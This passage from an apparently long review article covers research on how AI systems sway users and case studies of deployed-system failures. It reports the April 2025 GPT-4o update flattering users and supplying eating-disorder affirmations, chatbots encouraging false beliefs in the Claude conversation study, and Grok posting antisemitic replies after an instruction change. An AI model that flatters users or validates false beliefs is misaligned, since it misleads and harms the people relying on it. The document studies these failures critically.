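The contrast between trust and influence is less clear than the paper's title implies. The stronger labels lowered people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than the smallest effects on trust. The margin of error allows for a reduction of up to 0.20, which by a rough calculation is a third of the gap between the flattering and critical chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. The evidence on repairing the conflict is firmer, because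 the longest warning had almost no effect on it and the margin of error rules out an improvement of more than about 0.09.

Warnings may work better for judgements than for opinions because people can check a judgement against the thing being judged. Someone who learns that an AI misclassifies tissue samples can look at the cells again, but someone who learns that an autocomplete is biased can examine only their own opinion, which may already have shifted. To correct it, they would need to know how far it had shifted, and most participants in the autocomplete experiments thought it hadn't shifted at all.

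A biased source can also supply a good argument. If the assistant points out that the US constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment, that fact is still relevant to the death penalty after the writer learns of the bias, so it may be reasonable to keep the argument. But the assistant left out the arguments on the other side, and a warning doesn't supply them. Adding opposing arguments might therefore work better than a warning, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that chatbots include several perspectives in their answers.

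Flattery may be harder still to discount because it concerns the user rather than an outside fact. The labels did not reduce how understood and cared for people felt, and those feelings may have affected how they judged the quarrel. People may also accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest these explanations, but their experiment could not test them. None of these teams has tried the same warning on both a judgement task and an opinion task, so differences in wording or timing could explain some of the contrast.

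Mor Naaman, who worked on both the autocomplete and the Indian writing experiments, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help. Participants in the second autocomplete experiment had stated their opinions weeks earlier, but their opinions still shifted. Writing out their reasons just before seeing any suggestions might protect people better, because they could compare their own arguments with the assistant's.

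## Studies of AI systems in everyday use

Most of the experiments on advice and opinions were short. In ordinary life, people may use the same system for years, ignore much of what it offers, and hear other views from friends, colleagues and television. The effects found in the laboratory could therefore build up over time, or disappear among other influences.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

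A *feed algorithm* chooses and orders the posts each social media user sees, largely by predicting which ones will get clicks, likes and comments. It learns from users' behaviour and influences what they see next, so feeds are a natural place to look for the feedback loop between AI systems and their users. During the 2020 US presidential election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of users who had agreed to take part.

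In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, which puts the newest posts first, instead of the algorithmic one for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But their political knowledge, views on issues and *affective polarization* (hostility towards supporters of the other party) did not change significantly.

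A second experiment, with 23,377 users, tested whether Facebook polarizes people by surrounding them with like-minded people. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) moved posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feed for three months. This cut the share of posts from such sources from 53.7 to 36.2 percent. None of the eight attitude measures changed detectably, and the team could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

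Several things could explain this result. Only about 7 percent of what the median Facebook user saw was about politics, so even a large change to the feed made a small difference to someone's political information. People in the experiment also became more likely to click on or share the like-minded posts they still saw. And they had used Facebook before the experiment, so if the algorithm had already shaped their views, three months of a different feed might not have reversed the effect. Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the results depended on how many years someone had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against this last explanation. They reduced exposure to like-minded posts but considered it unethical to increase it, so they couldn't test whether more exposure would have had an effect.

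### Switching an algorithm on

In 2023, users of X, formerly Twitter, could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could test the effects of switching feeds in either direction without the company's help. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they randomly assigned 4,965 US users to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed before the study, and the rest the algorithmic one.

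| | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic | Stayed on algorithmic | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's overall views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off moved them a statistically insignificant 0.017 in the same direction. By a rough calculation, the margin of error rules out a shift back of more than about 0.03, so too few participants cannot alone explain the difference between switching it on and off. Neither switch affected which party people supported or their affective polarization.

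The team attributes this to a change in whom people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts from political activists and fewer than half as many from news organisations, and conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. People who switched to it began following conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Anyone who turned the algorithm off would keep seeing posts from the accounts they had followed. If the same happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiments were too late to detect it, because the participants had already built their networks with the algorithm's help.

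*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) provides separate evidence that following different accounts can change people's views. In a field experiment during the 2024 US election, young adults received incentives to follow progressive-minded video creators, and their policy attitudes moved to the left. But differences between users could also explain the results of the X experiment. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but these users may also have differed from the others in ways that nobody measured, such as how much they like to control what they see. The political effects also seemed to be confined to Republicans and independents.

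The experiment doesn't show that anyone at X wanted to promote conservative views. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined real users' feeds from before the platform became X. Its results were more consistent with the algorithm rewarding agitating posts, or accounts that the platform's owner, Elon Musk, paid attention to, than with it favouring right-leaning accounts for their politics. An objective such as engagement can therefore give a feed a political lean that its developers never specified.

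### Reordering posts by what they contain

Researchers can also test feeds that no platform offers. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that intercepted people's X feeds and used a language model to look for eight kinds of hostile political content, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between parties. A post counted as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 people. After a three-day baseline, they saw either fewer of these posts, more of them or their usual feed.

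On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated supporters of the other party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated them 2.5 degrees colder. The number of hostile posts also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not how they remembered feeling over the week.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. It compared the ordinary feeds with five alternatives among 9,386 people. One alternative moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up the feed, and another added stories from 95 credible news sources. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on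 well-being or news knowledge, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Use of X rose by 0.32 minutes a day, while use of Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes and Reddit by 0.2.

The results conflict less with Meta's than they seem to. An effect of 0.027 is far smaller than the 0.12 that Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out. The experiments also changed different things. A like-minded friend's post may be a holiday photograph, whereas Piccardi and colleagues selected posts for their hostility. The evidence so far suggests that feeds can change political attitudes slightly, on average, over weeks or months, and that the effect depends on which posts the algorithm promotes and what people have already seen.

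These estimates may understate the effect of a platform changing its algorithm for everyone. The browser extensions worked only on computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw the usual feed there. Stray and colleagues also expect that writers would adapt to a new ranking, and that some would become calmer if calm posts reached more readers. An experiment on a few thousand readers leaves writers' incentives almost unchanged, so it can't measure how their responses to the algorithm would in turn change the posts it ranks.

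### A judge and a bail score

Officials given a risk score have to make a decision, unlike social media users, who can scroll past a post. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, describes a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, as the first randomised field test of how such scores affect judges. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data from about 1,900 of the trial's cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

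After an arrest in Dane County, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or require a cash deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risks that they will miss a hearing, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula then turns these estimates into a recommendation. For a study, researchers calculated the recommendation for every case but gave it to the judge in only about half of them, chosen at random.

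| Recommendation and decision | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release on a promise | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both favoured cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Tool favoured cash bail, judge released on a promise | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool favoured release on a promise, judge set cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

When the recommendation was available, the judge departed from it in 24.5 percent of cases. Without seeing it, they would have disagreed with it in about 30 percent, so most of their agreement was not deference to the tool. Seeing the recommendation removed fewer than one in five of the judge's disagreements, whereas people in the laboratory task with sad and happy faces gave way to the supposed AI in a third of theirs. The judge used cash bail about as often without the recommendation (25.2 percent) as with it (25.6 percent).

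To find out whether the decisions improved, the researchers had to deal with missing outcomes. If someone has to pay bail, nobody can observe whether they would have returned to court on a promise alone. Random assignment offers a way around this. Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and that *N* of each 100 would return if released on a promise:

- Without the tool, the judge releases 70 people on a promise. Of these, 56 return and 14 don't. The judge has therefore required cash from *N* − 56 people who would have returned anyway, which makes *N* − 42 mistakes in total.
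- With the tool, the judge releases 72. Of these, 59 return and 13 don't. The total is 13 + (*N* − 59), or *N* − 46.

The tool has prevented four mistakes, whatever the value of *N*. In the actual trial, this method showed no significant improvement in the judge's accuracy. It also showed that always following the tool would probably have been worse, mainly because more people who posed no problem would have had to pay.

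The trial evaluated only one judge, so it can't show how other judges would respond. The judge also decided both kinds of case and may have carried habits from one to the other, just as volunteers in the laboratory carried an AI's errors into tasks they did alone. If so, the trial would underestimate the tool's influence. Other evidence also suggests that judges use scores selectively. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the introduction of risk scores in sentencing and found that judges changed their practices but systematically departed from the recommendations. They detected no gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

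### Deciding which families to visit

A larger trial found better results in child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, studied teams of social workers in a US county who had minutes to decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needed an investigation. The teams could visit only about 30 percent of the reported families. For a randomly selected part of a sample of 4,681, they could consult a score from 1 to 20 that estimated a child's risk of entering foster care within two years. They looked at the score in at least 73 percent of those decisions.

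Access to the score reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent, although the teams investigated about as many families as before. They investigated more children who later proved to be at risk of harm and fewer who were in better health, but not simply by choosing the highest scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the tool saved them from searching through a family's history and left more time to consider what had changed. A score can therefore improve decisions even when people don't follow it, so how often they depart from it doesn't show whether it is useful.

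Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income were about half as large with the tool, but these estimates were not statistically significant. The evidence is stronger that teams with the tool investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at rates closer to those for other low-scoring children, without a detectable increase in harm. But only 4 percent of the sample was Black, and Grimon and Mills recommend caution about the results for this group.

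The score could have inherited past unfairness because it was trained on officials' earlier decisions to place children in foster care. To measure harm, Grimon and Mills used hospital records instead of the agency's findings. This avoids the problem in the predictive policing model, where the police find more crime wherever they send more patrols. Without an independent measure, the agency might have mistaken a change in whom it investigated for a change in which children were in danger.

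Many volunteers in the laboratory received deliberately bad advice and knew little else about the case. The social workers had a useful score, information the score left out, and colleagues to discuss it with. The judge also had other information, but the tool did not improve the judge's decisions. Whether a score helps may depend on whether it gives people something they lack. Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers using the tool did better than the tool would have alone. This comparison is less secure than the main result, because the study did not randomly assign any families to decisions made by the tool alone.

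### Forecasters before and after ChatGPT

Millions of people can consult the same chatbot, whereas a bail score affects one court. If the chatbot's mistakes spread to its users, their errors should come to resemble its own. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for this effect on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The site records how the crowd's estimate changes and the outcome of each event, so researchers can measure errors over time.

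Spiro gave 568 questions with known answers to versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models tended to make the same mistakes, so asking a second chatbot was a poor check on the first. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

To see whether people had taken on these errors, Spiro sorted questions by topic and calculated how far forecasts in each topic were too high or too low. The table gives the average errors in percentage points. For example, the models' probabilities for technology questions were 24.9 points too high on average.

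| Topic | Models | People before ChatGPT | People after ChatGPT | Questions before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | +7.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 | 20 and 11 |
| Geopolitics | +7.4 | +6.8 | −6.5 | 90 and 19 |
| Health | +12.1 | −1.6 | +16.8 | 34 and 6 |
| Society | +16.7 | +13.3 | +2.7 | 31 and 15 |
| Technology | +24.9 | +25.0 | −8.1 | 16 and 8 |

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the correlation between the human and model patterns fell from 0.87 to −0.28. It should have risen if the models' errors had spread to people. Spiro suggests that forecasters may have learned where chatbots go wrong and corrected for it, that the later questions may have been of a different kind, or that the fall may be due to chance.

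The fall in correlation may be due to chance, because each correlation is based on only five topics and the change was not statistically significant. Most of the fall comes from technology, which had only eight questions in the later period. Without that topic, the correlations are 0.55 before and 0.41 after. There is therefore little evidence that people moved away from the models' errors, and none that those errors spread as expected.

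Spiro also followed 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but this could be because both were getting closer to the truth. After allowing for that, the crowd moved only about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points between its earlier forecast and the models' answer. This is compatible with no influence, and the study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect that small.

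Metaculus is also an unlikely place for chatbots to mislead people, because its forecasters were considerably more accurate than the models. Nobody knows which forecasters used a chatbot, and all of them could after November 2022, so the study has no comparison group without access. Spiro collected the models' answers in 2025, from newer versions than forecasters could have consulted in early 2023.

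The high correlation before ChatGPT may be the more useful finding. Spiro interprets it as a sign that the models learned existing human errors from their training data. A chatbot might then preserve those errors by confirming what people already believe. This effect would be hard to detect because people would keep making the same errors as before. Spiro's data are consistent with this idea but do not test it.

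### Patterns in conversations with Claude

The most direct evidence about chatbots in everyday life is in companies' records of conversations, which outsiders can rarely see. *Who's in Charge?*, by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, used 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine someone's control over their own life:

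- *Reality distortion*: Claude encourages a false belief, for example by confirming that the user's colleagues are part of a plot.
- *Value judgement distortion*: the user leaves a moral judgement to Claude, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- *Action distortion*: the user lets Claude make a personal decision or write a personal message, and appears to follow it word for word.

AI models read the conversations to protect privacy. A small model discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger one rated the potential for each kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe", so the figures are better treated as rough estimates than as exact counts.

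Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

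These ratings describe potential harm, and the researchers found signs of actual harm less often. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In another 0.018 percent, they had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. One typical remark was "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot. But the researchers can't tell from the logs what would have happened without Claude. Someone who already believed in a plot might have confronted a colleague anyway, or found encouragement on an internet forum.

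Users can rate Claude's answers thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. The share was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and shown signs of regret. Developers therefore seem able to detect harm from ratings only when the user has noticed it. This agrees with the laboratory finding that people like flattering chatbots, although users who leave ratings may not be typical.

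The researchers also tested whether this approval could affect training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used one of Anthropic's reward models to select the best. This selection did not change the share of harmful answers much. The reward model had been trained to score honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may be why it did not favor harmful answers as users apparently did. Training directly on thumbs-up ratings might produce a worse result, but the experiment did not test this.

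In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, the potential for distortion became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025. Anthropic had released new models shortly before, but the increase continued over several months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or the people who left ratings may have changed. For example, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have had reason to complain about them, so personal conversations would have made up a larger share of the sample.

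To separate these explanations, Anthropic could randomly assign some users to the older model and others to the newer one during the same weeks. A survey some months later would show whether any difference between the groups had lasted. Researchers outside the company can reuse the published classification prompts, but they can't run this experiment without access to its users.

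## Four cases of failure in deployed systems

Severe harm may be too rare to explain with an experiment or a sample of logs. An investigation of a single failure can recover details that are lost in averages, such as which warning someone ignored. Outsiders can check some failures much more thoroughly than others. Dutch investigators of a benefits scandal had legal powers and internal documents, whereas the main accounts of two chatbot failures come from the companies responsible. The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry into a missile strike on an Iranian school.

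### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch state pays working parents a large part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later. In 2013, under political pressure to stop fraud, the tax administration introduced a model that scored applications for risk and selected the highest-scoring ones for staff to examine. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications. One of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority judged the use of this input unlawful and discriminatory. The newspaper Trouw later reported that a low income also raised the score.

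Amnesty found that the officials who handled flagged applications received no explanation of the score. They could stop a family's payments and demand contracts, invoices and proof that the parents had paid their own share of the costs. If part of that proof was missing, the tax office often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €500 of its own contribution might have to repay all of it. When officials attributed a debt to intent or gross negligence, they refused the family a normal payment plan. Some parents lost their savings or their homes.

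Families also entered this process in ways other than being selected by the model, so the number of families harmed is not a count of the model's mistakes. Officials investigated whole groups of families who used the same childminding agency. When they suspected some Ghanaian applicants of fraud, they requested data on all applicants with Ghanaian nationality.

Each family saw only its own letters, so the pattern took years to emerge. The lawyer Eva González Pérez noticed that parents at one agency were losing their benefits at the same time. The National Ombudsman criticised the tax office in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament kept asking for documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), which concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The committee blamed the tax office,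 but also ministers, parliament and the administrative courts, the highest of which had upheld full repayment until 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

The remedy changed both the model and the organisation. The tax administration dropped citizenship as an input in 2018 and later stopped using the model. The state abandoned the all-or-nothing repayments and offered each affected parent at least €30,000, and tens of thousands qualified.

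A test of the model alone could have caught the discrimination. Testers needed only to change the citizenship on an application, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score rose. The test wouldn't have revealed the repayment rule that turned a high score into a ruinous debt, because that rule was in the law and in office practice. A model that treated citizens and non-citizens identically would still have sent families into that process, only in different proportions. Accuracy tests might even have been reassuring, because if officials had recorded missing paperwork as an incorrect application, a model that predicted their verdicts well would have looked accurate.

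### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The developer's choice is easier to trace in the case of GPT-4o, then the main model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's post-training combines several reward signals, each with its own weight. These include whether an answer is correct and safe, and whether users like it.

In the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used more recent data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

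Testing each change separately can miss this. Suppose the old training scored a frank answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of two changes reduces that lead by 2 points. The frank answer still wins by 1 point after either change alone, but loses by 1 point after both. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of models trained with and without each change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the effect came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

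Like the email assistant's log of picks, a thumbs-up doesn't record why someone liked an answer. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, make the same criticism of RLHF's paired comparisons. They analysed how 1,500 people in 75 countries described, in their own words, how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 percent, although people meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, others expert opinion and others unpopular views. The survey participants were paid and gave brief answers, so the results don't show what ChatGPT's users wanted. But someone who sincerely asks for the truth in a survey can still give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer during a conversation.

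The updated model flattered people, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one test, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes to Bloomberg, someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

Much less is known about how people acted on such answers. Users complained publicly, but OpenAI's accounts don't include an estimate of how many followed bad advice. The experiments on sycophantic advice suggest that some would have become more convinced they were right in a quarrel. But the update was fully available for only a few days, and nobody has published a follow-up study of its users.

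Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's skills and behaviour generally had good results. People also seemed to like the model in an *A/B test*, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their responses with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI put the users' approval ahead of the testers' unease and launched the model.

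The A/B test included real people, as a sociotechnical critic would want, but its results were misleading. It measured approval, which was part of what training had increased, so it was unlikely to reveal that approval had become a poor guide. A measure independent of users' immediate reactions would have been more useful, as hospital records were in the child-protection trial.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

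OpenAI also promised to change how it approves releases. Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality would be enough to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results were good. The company said it would add sycophancy tests, let volunteers try some models early, and publish known limitations even for small updates. The software developer Simon Willison likened OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage. The account is a useful record of what OpenAI intended, but it can't show whether the new procedures worked.

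In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A rating some months later could capture regret that a thumbs-up misses, but it has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because by then the chatbot may have changed what the person wants.

In this case, testing the model alone would probably have revealed the problem. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions the same accounts of quarrels in which the writer was at fault, as Cheng and colleagues did, and counted how often each version sided with the writer. OpenAI already had researchers studying related problems, but their work wasn't part of the release process, so the gap was as much organisational as technical. Hopkins and colleagues want developers to measure sycophancy before release and monitor harm afterwards,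 much as regulators track the side effects of medicines.

### Grok's changed instructions

Developers can change a chatbot's behavior without training it further. In July 2025, xAI changed the instructions for the version of its chatbot Grok that replies to posts on X. xAI told Grok not to worry about offending people who were politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. Grok then published antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". Some users goaded it into going further and spread the results.

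People noticed the fault within hours because the replies were public. xAI deleted posts, temporarily limited what Grok could do, and apologised on 12 July. It said that a change to code outside the underlying language model had been active for about 16 hours, and that the instructions had led Grok to echo extremist views in the threads it was answering. The company removed the instructions and promised to publish the new ones, but did not claim to have retrained the model.

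Organisational changes are harder to judge. In May 2025, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and promised stricter review and round-the-clock monitoring. However much of this xAI had done by July, it did not prevent the failure that month.

Testing the model with its old instructions would have missed the problem, and testing the new instructions with polite questions might have missed it too. The test needed the exact new instructions and a thread of hostile posts. This is still a laboratory test without users, but it covers the whole product rather than just the weights. An evaluator who approved Grok's weights in June would have had no reason to test again in July, since xAI said the weights had not changed.

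### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 people, 120 of them children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) cites an independent count of 157, including 123 children.

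The US military chose to plan its strikes with Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes how Maven combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests and ranks targets, and lets staff plan in minutes what used to take hours or days. Maven also used Anthropic's Claude to summarise documents. More than 1,000 strikes took place in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had also scaled back the office responsible for preventing accidental attacks on civilians.

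The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a US military investigation, citing officials and people briefed on it. They said officers at US Central Command, which directs American forces in the region, had created the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, adds that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late.

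The published accounts don't establish what Maven did with that entry, including whether it suggested this building, how it ranked the target, or what it showed the people who approved the strike. Albergotti's sources say that human reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the day or two before the strike, but would have had little reason to doubt it unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. Commanders could also have requested a separate check of the underlying intelligence, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether they did.

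Explanations of the strike have changed as more information has leaked:

- In March, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. They thought AI might have prevented the mistake, since even an internet search could have turned up the school.
- heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays an account that blames outdated data combined with a fast, software-supported process and too little human review.
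- In September, International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that an unreleased Pentagon review had found three contributing causes: outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-harm staff and reliance on Palantir's system.
- Other press reports that cite US officials, according to O'Connor, blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.
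- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in September.

Palantir's statement and the reports of over-reliance could both be true, because software can work as designed while the people using it check its output too little. To find out whether that happened, investigators would need Maven's logs for that day, which might show how long reviewers spent on each target, whether they opened the original images and how often they rejected a suggestion. Rejection rates from before the military adopted Maven would also help, because the old process may have been no more careful. Over-reliance on AI is a plausible explanation and fits the experiments on automation bias, but nobody outside the inquiry can test it without such records.

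The deaths were public at once, but according to O'Connor, the Pentagon still hadn't published the findings of its investigation by 26 November. Egypt Independent reports that investigators submitted them to Central Command in April, and that an official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and needed further study. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) described pressure from Congress to publish them.

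In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the mission also rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that the US had deliberately targeted the building. The outdated database may still have been a cause, since officers may aim at a building because their records wrongly describe it as military, but the finding bears on their legal duty to check the target.

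The remedies made public so far mostly involve more software. heise online describes an internal plan to make Maven a permanent, centrally funded programme. Some targeting experts want automatic comparisons with public maps, which could flag a possible school for human review. By November Palantir was also emphasising civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). Such features could help, but Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for them. Lewis was more concerned about whether anyone checks the results afterwards. Someone still has to read an automatic warning and have the time and authority to stop a strike.

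Testing the model alone would probably not have prevented this failure. If the leaked accounts are right, the crucial error was already in the database, so Maven could have recognised every object correctly and still passed on a school as a naval facility. Its image recognition also needs checking, since Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times put its accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts, and below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. For this failure, a more relevant test would plant outdated entries among practice targets, give reviewers a wartime workload and count how many of those entries they caught.

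### How failures become known

Reporters and inquiries examined these four systems because something had gone visibly wrong. Anyone on X could see Grok's posts, and ChatGPT's users could compare screenshots. The Dutch families suffered far more than most ChatGPT users, but outsiders took years to connect their cases. A fault that does a little harm to many people, such as a benefits model that makes honest applicants wait an extra month, might never attract a journalist. Known failures are therefore likely to be more sudden, more severe or easier to see than failures in general.

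Databases of AI incidents reflect this selection and sometimes add mistakes. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an AI-generated entry based on early news coverage, lists Maven's recommendations as a cause of the school strike, although the cause was disputed then and still is. The AI Incident Database is more careful and labels the involvement of Palantir and Anthropic as alleged, but its entry is based on two reports. Counting such entries to see whether AI is becoming more dangerous would partly measure press coverage.

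To measure how often something happens, researchers need to count all the occasions when it could have happened. Anthropic had such a count when it studied how people ask Claude for personal guidance. Willison quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38 percent of conversations about spirituality and 25 percent of those about relationships. No comparable figure exists for mistaken strikes in the war in Iran, where O'Connor reports that 13,000 targets were struck within a month. To estimate how many were mistakes, investigators would have to examine a random sample of the strikes, including ones nobody had complained about.

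Successful launches also help show how much weight testers' doubts deserve. Expert testers felt that GPT-4o was "slightly off" before the failed update launched, but they may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. Their feeling may therefore look like a clearer warning in hindsight than it was at the time. If testers felt uneasy before ten launches and one went wrong, their unease would justify a few more days of testing, though perhaps not a cancelled release. OpenAI could work this out from its records of past launches, if someone wrote the doubts down at the time.

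## Governing processes and social effects as well as models

A laboratory test would probably have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but no test of Maven's image recognition would have found an outdated entry in a target database. *Process governance* addresses failures like the outdated entry through rules on how people build, deploy and oversee a system, rather than tests of the model's outputs.

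### Harms that a model test cannot detect

In *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the research institute Data & Society, Chen and Metcalf want policymakers to ask what surrounds a technology, what problem it can actually solve, and who holds power over whom. They illustrate each question with a case.

Duke University Hospital introduced Sepsis Watch, a machine learning tool that warns staff about sepsis, a deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers had planned around physicians' expertise, but nurses and technicians ended up doing most of the work of running it and interpreting its warnings. A test of whether the model flagged the right patients couldn't have shown that the hospital needed to train other staff before the warnings were useful.

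In 2016, US lawmakers required home health aides paid through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to use an app that tracks their location and logs their activities. Lawmakers wanted to reduce fraud and wasted time, but much of an aide's work doesn't divide into tasks that an app can log, and aides felt burdened and watched. Even if the app recorded every visit correctly, it could have made care worse.

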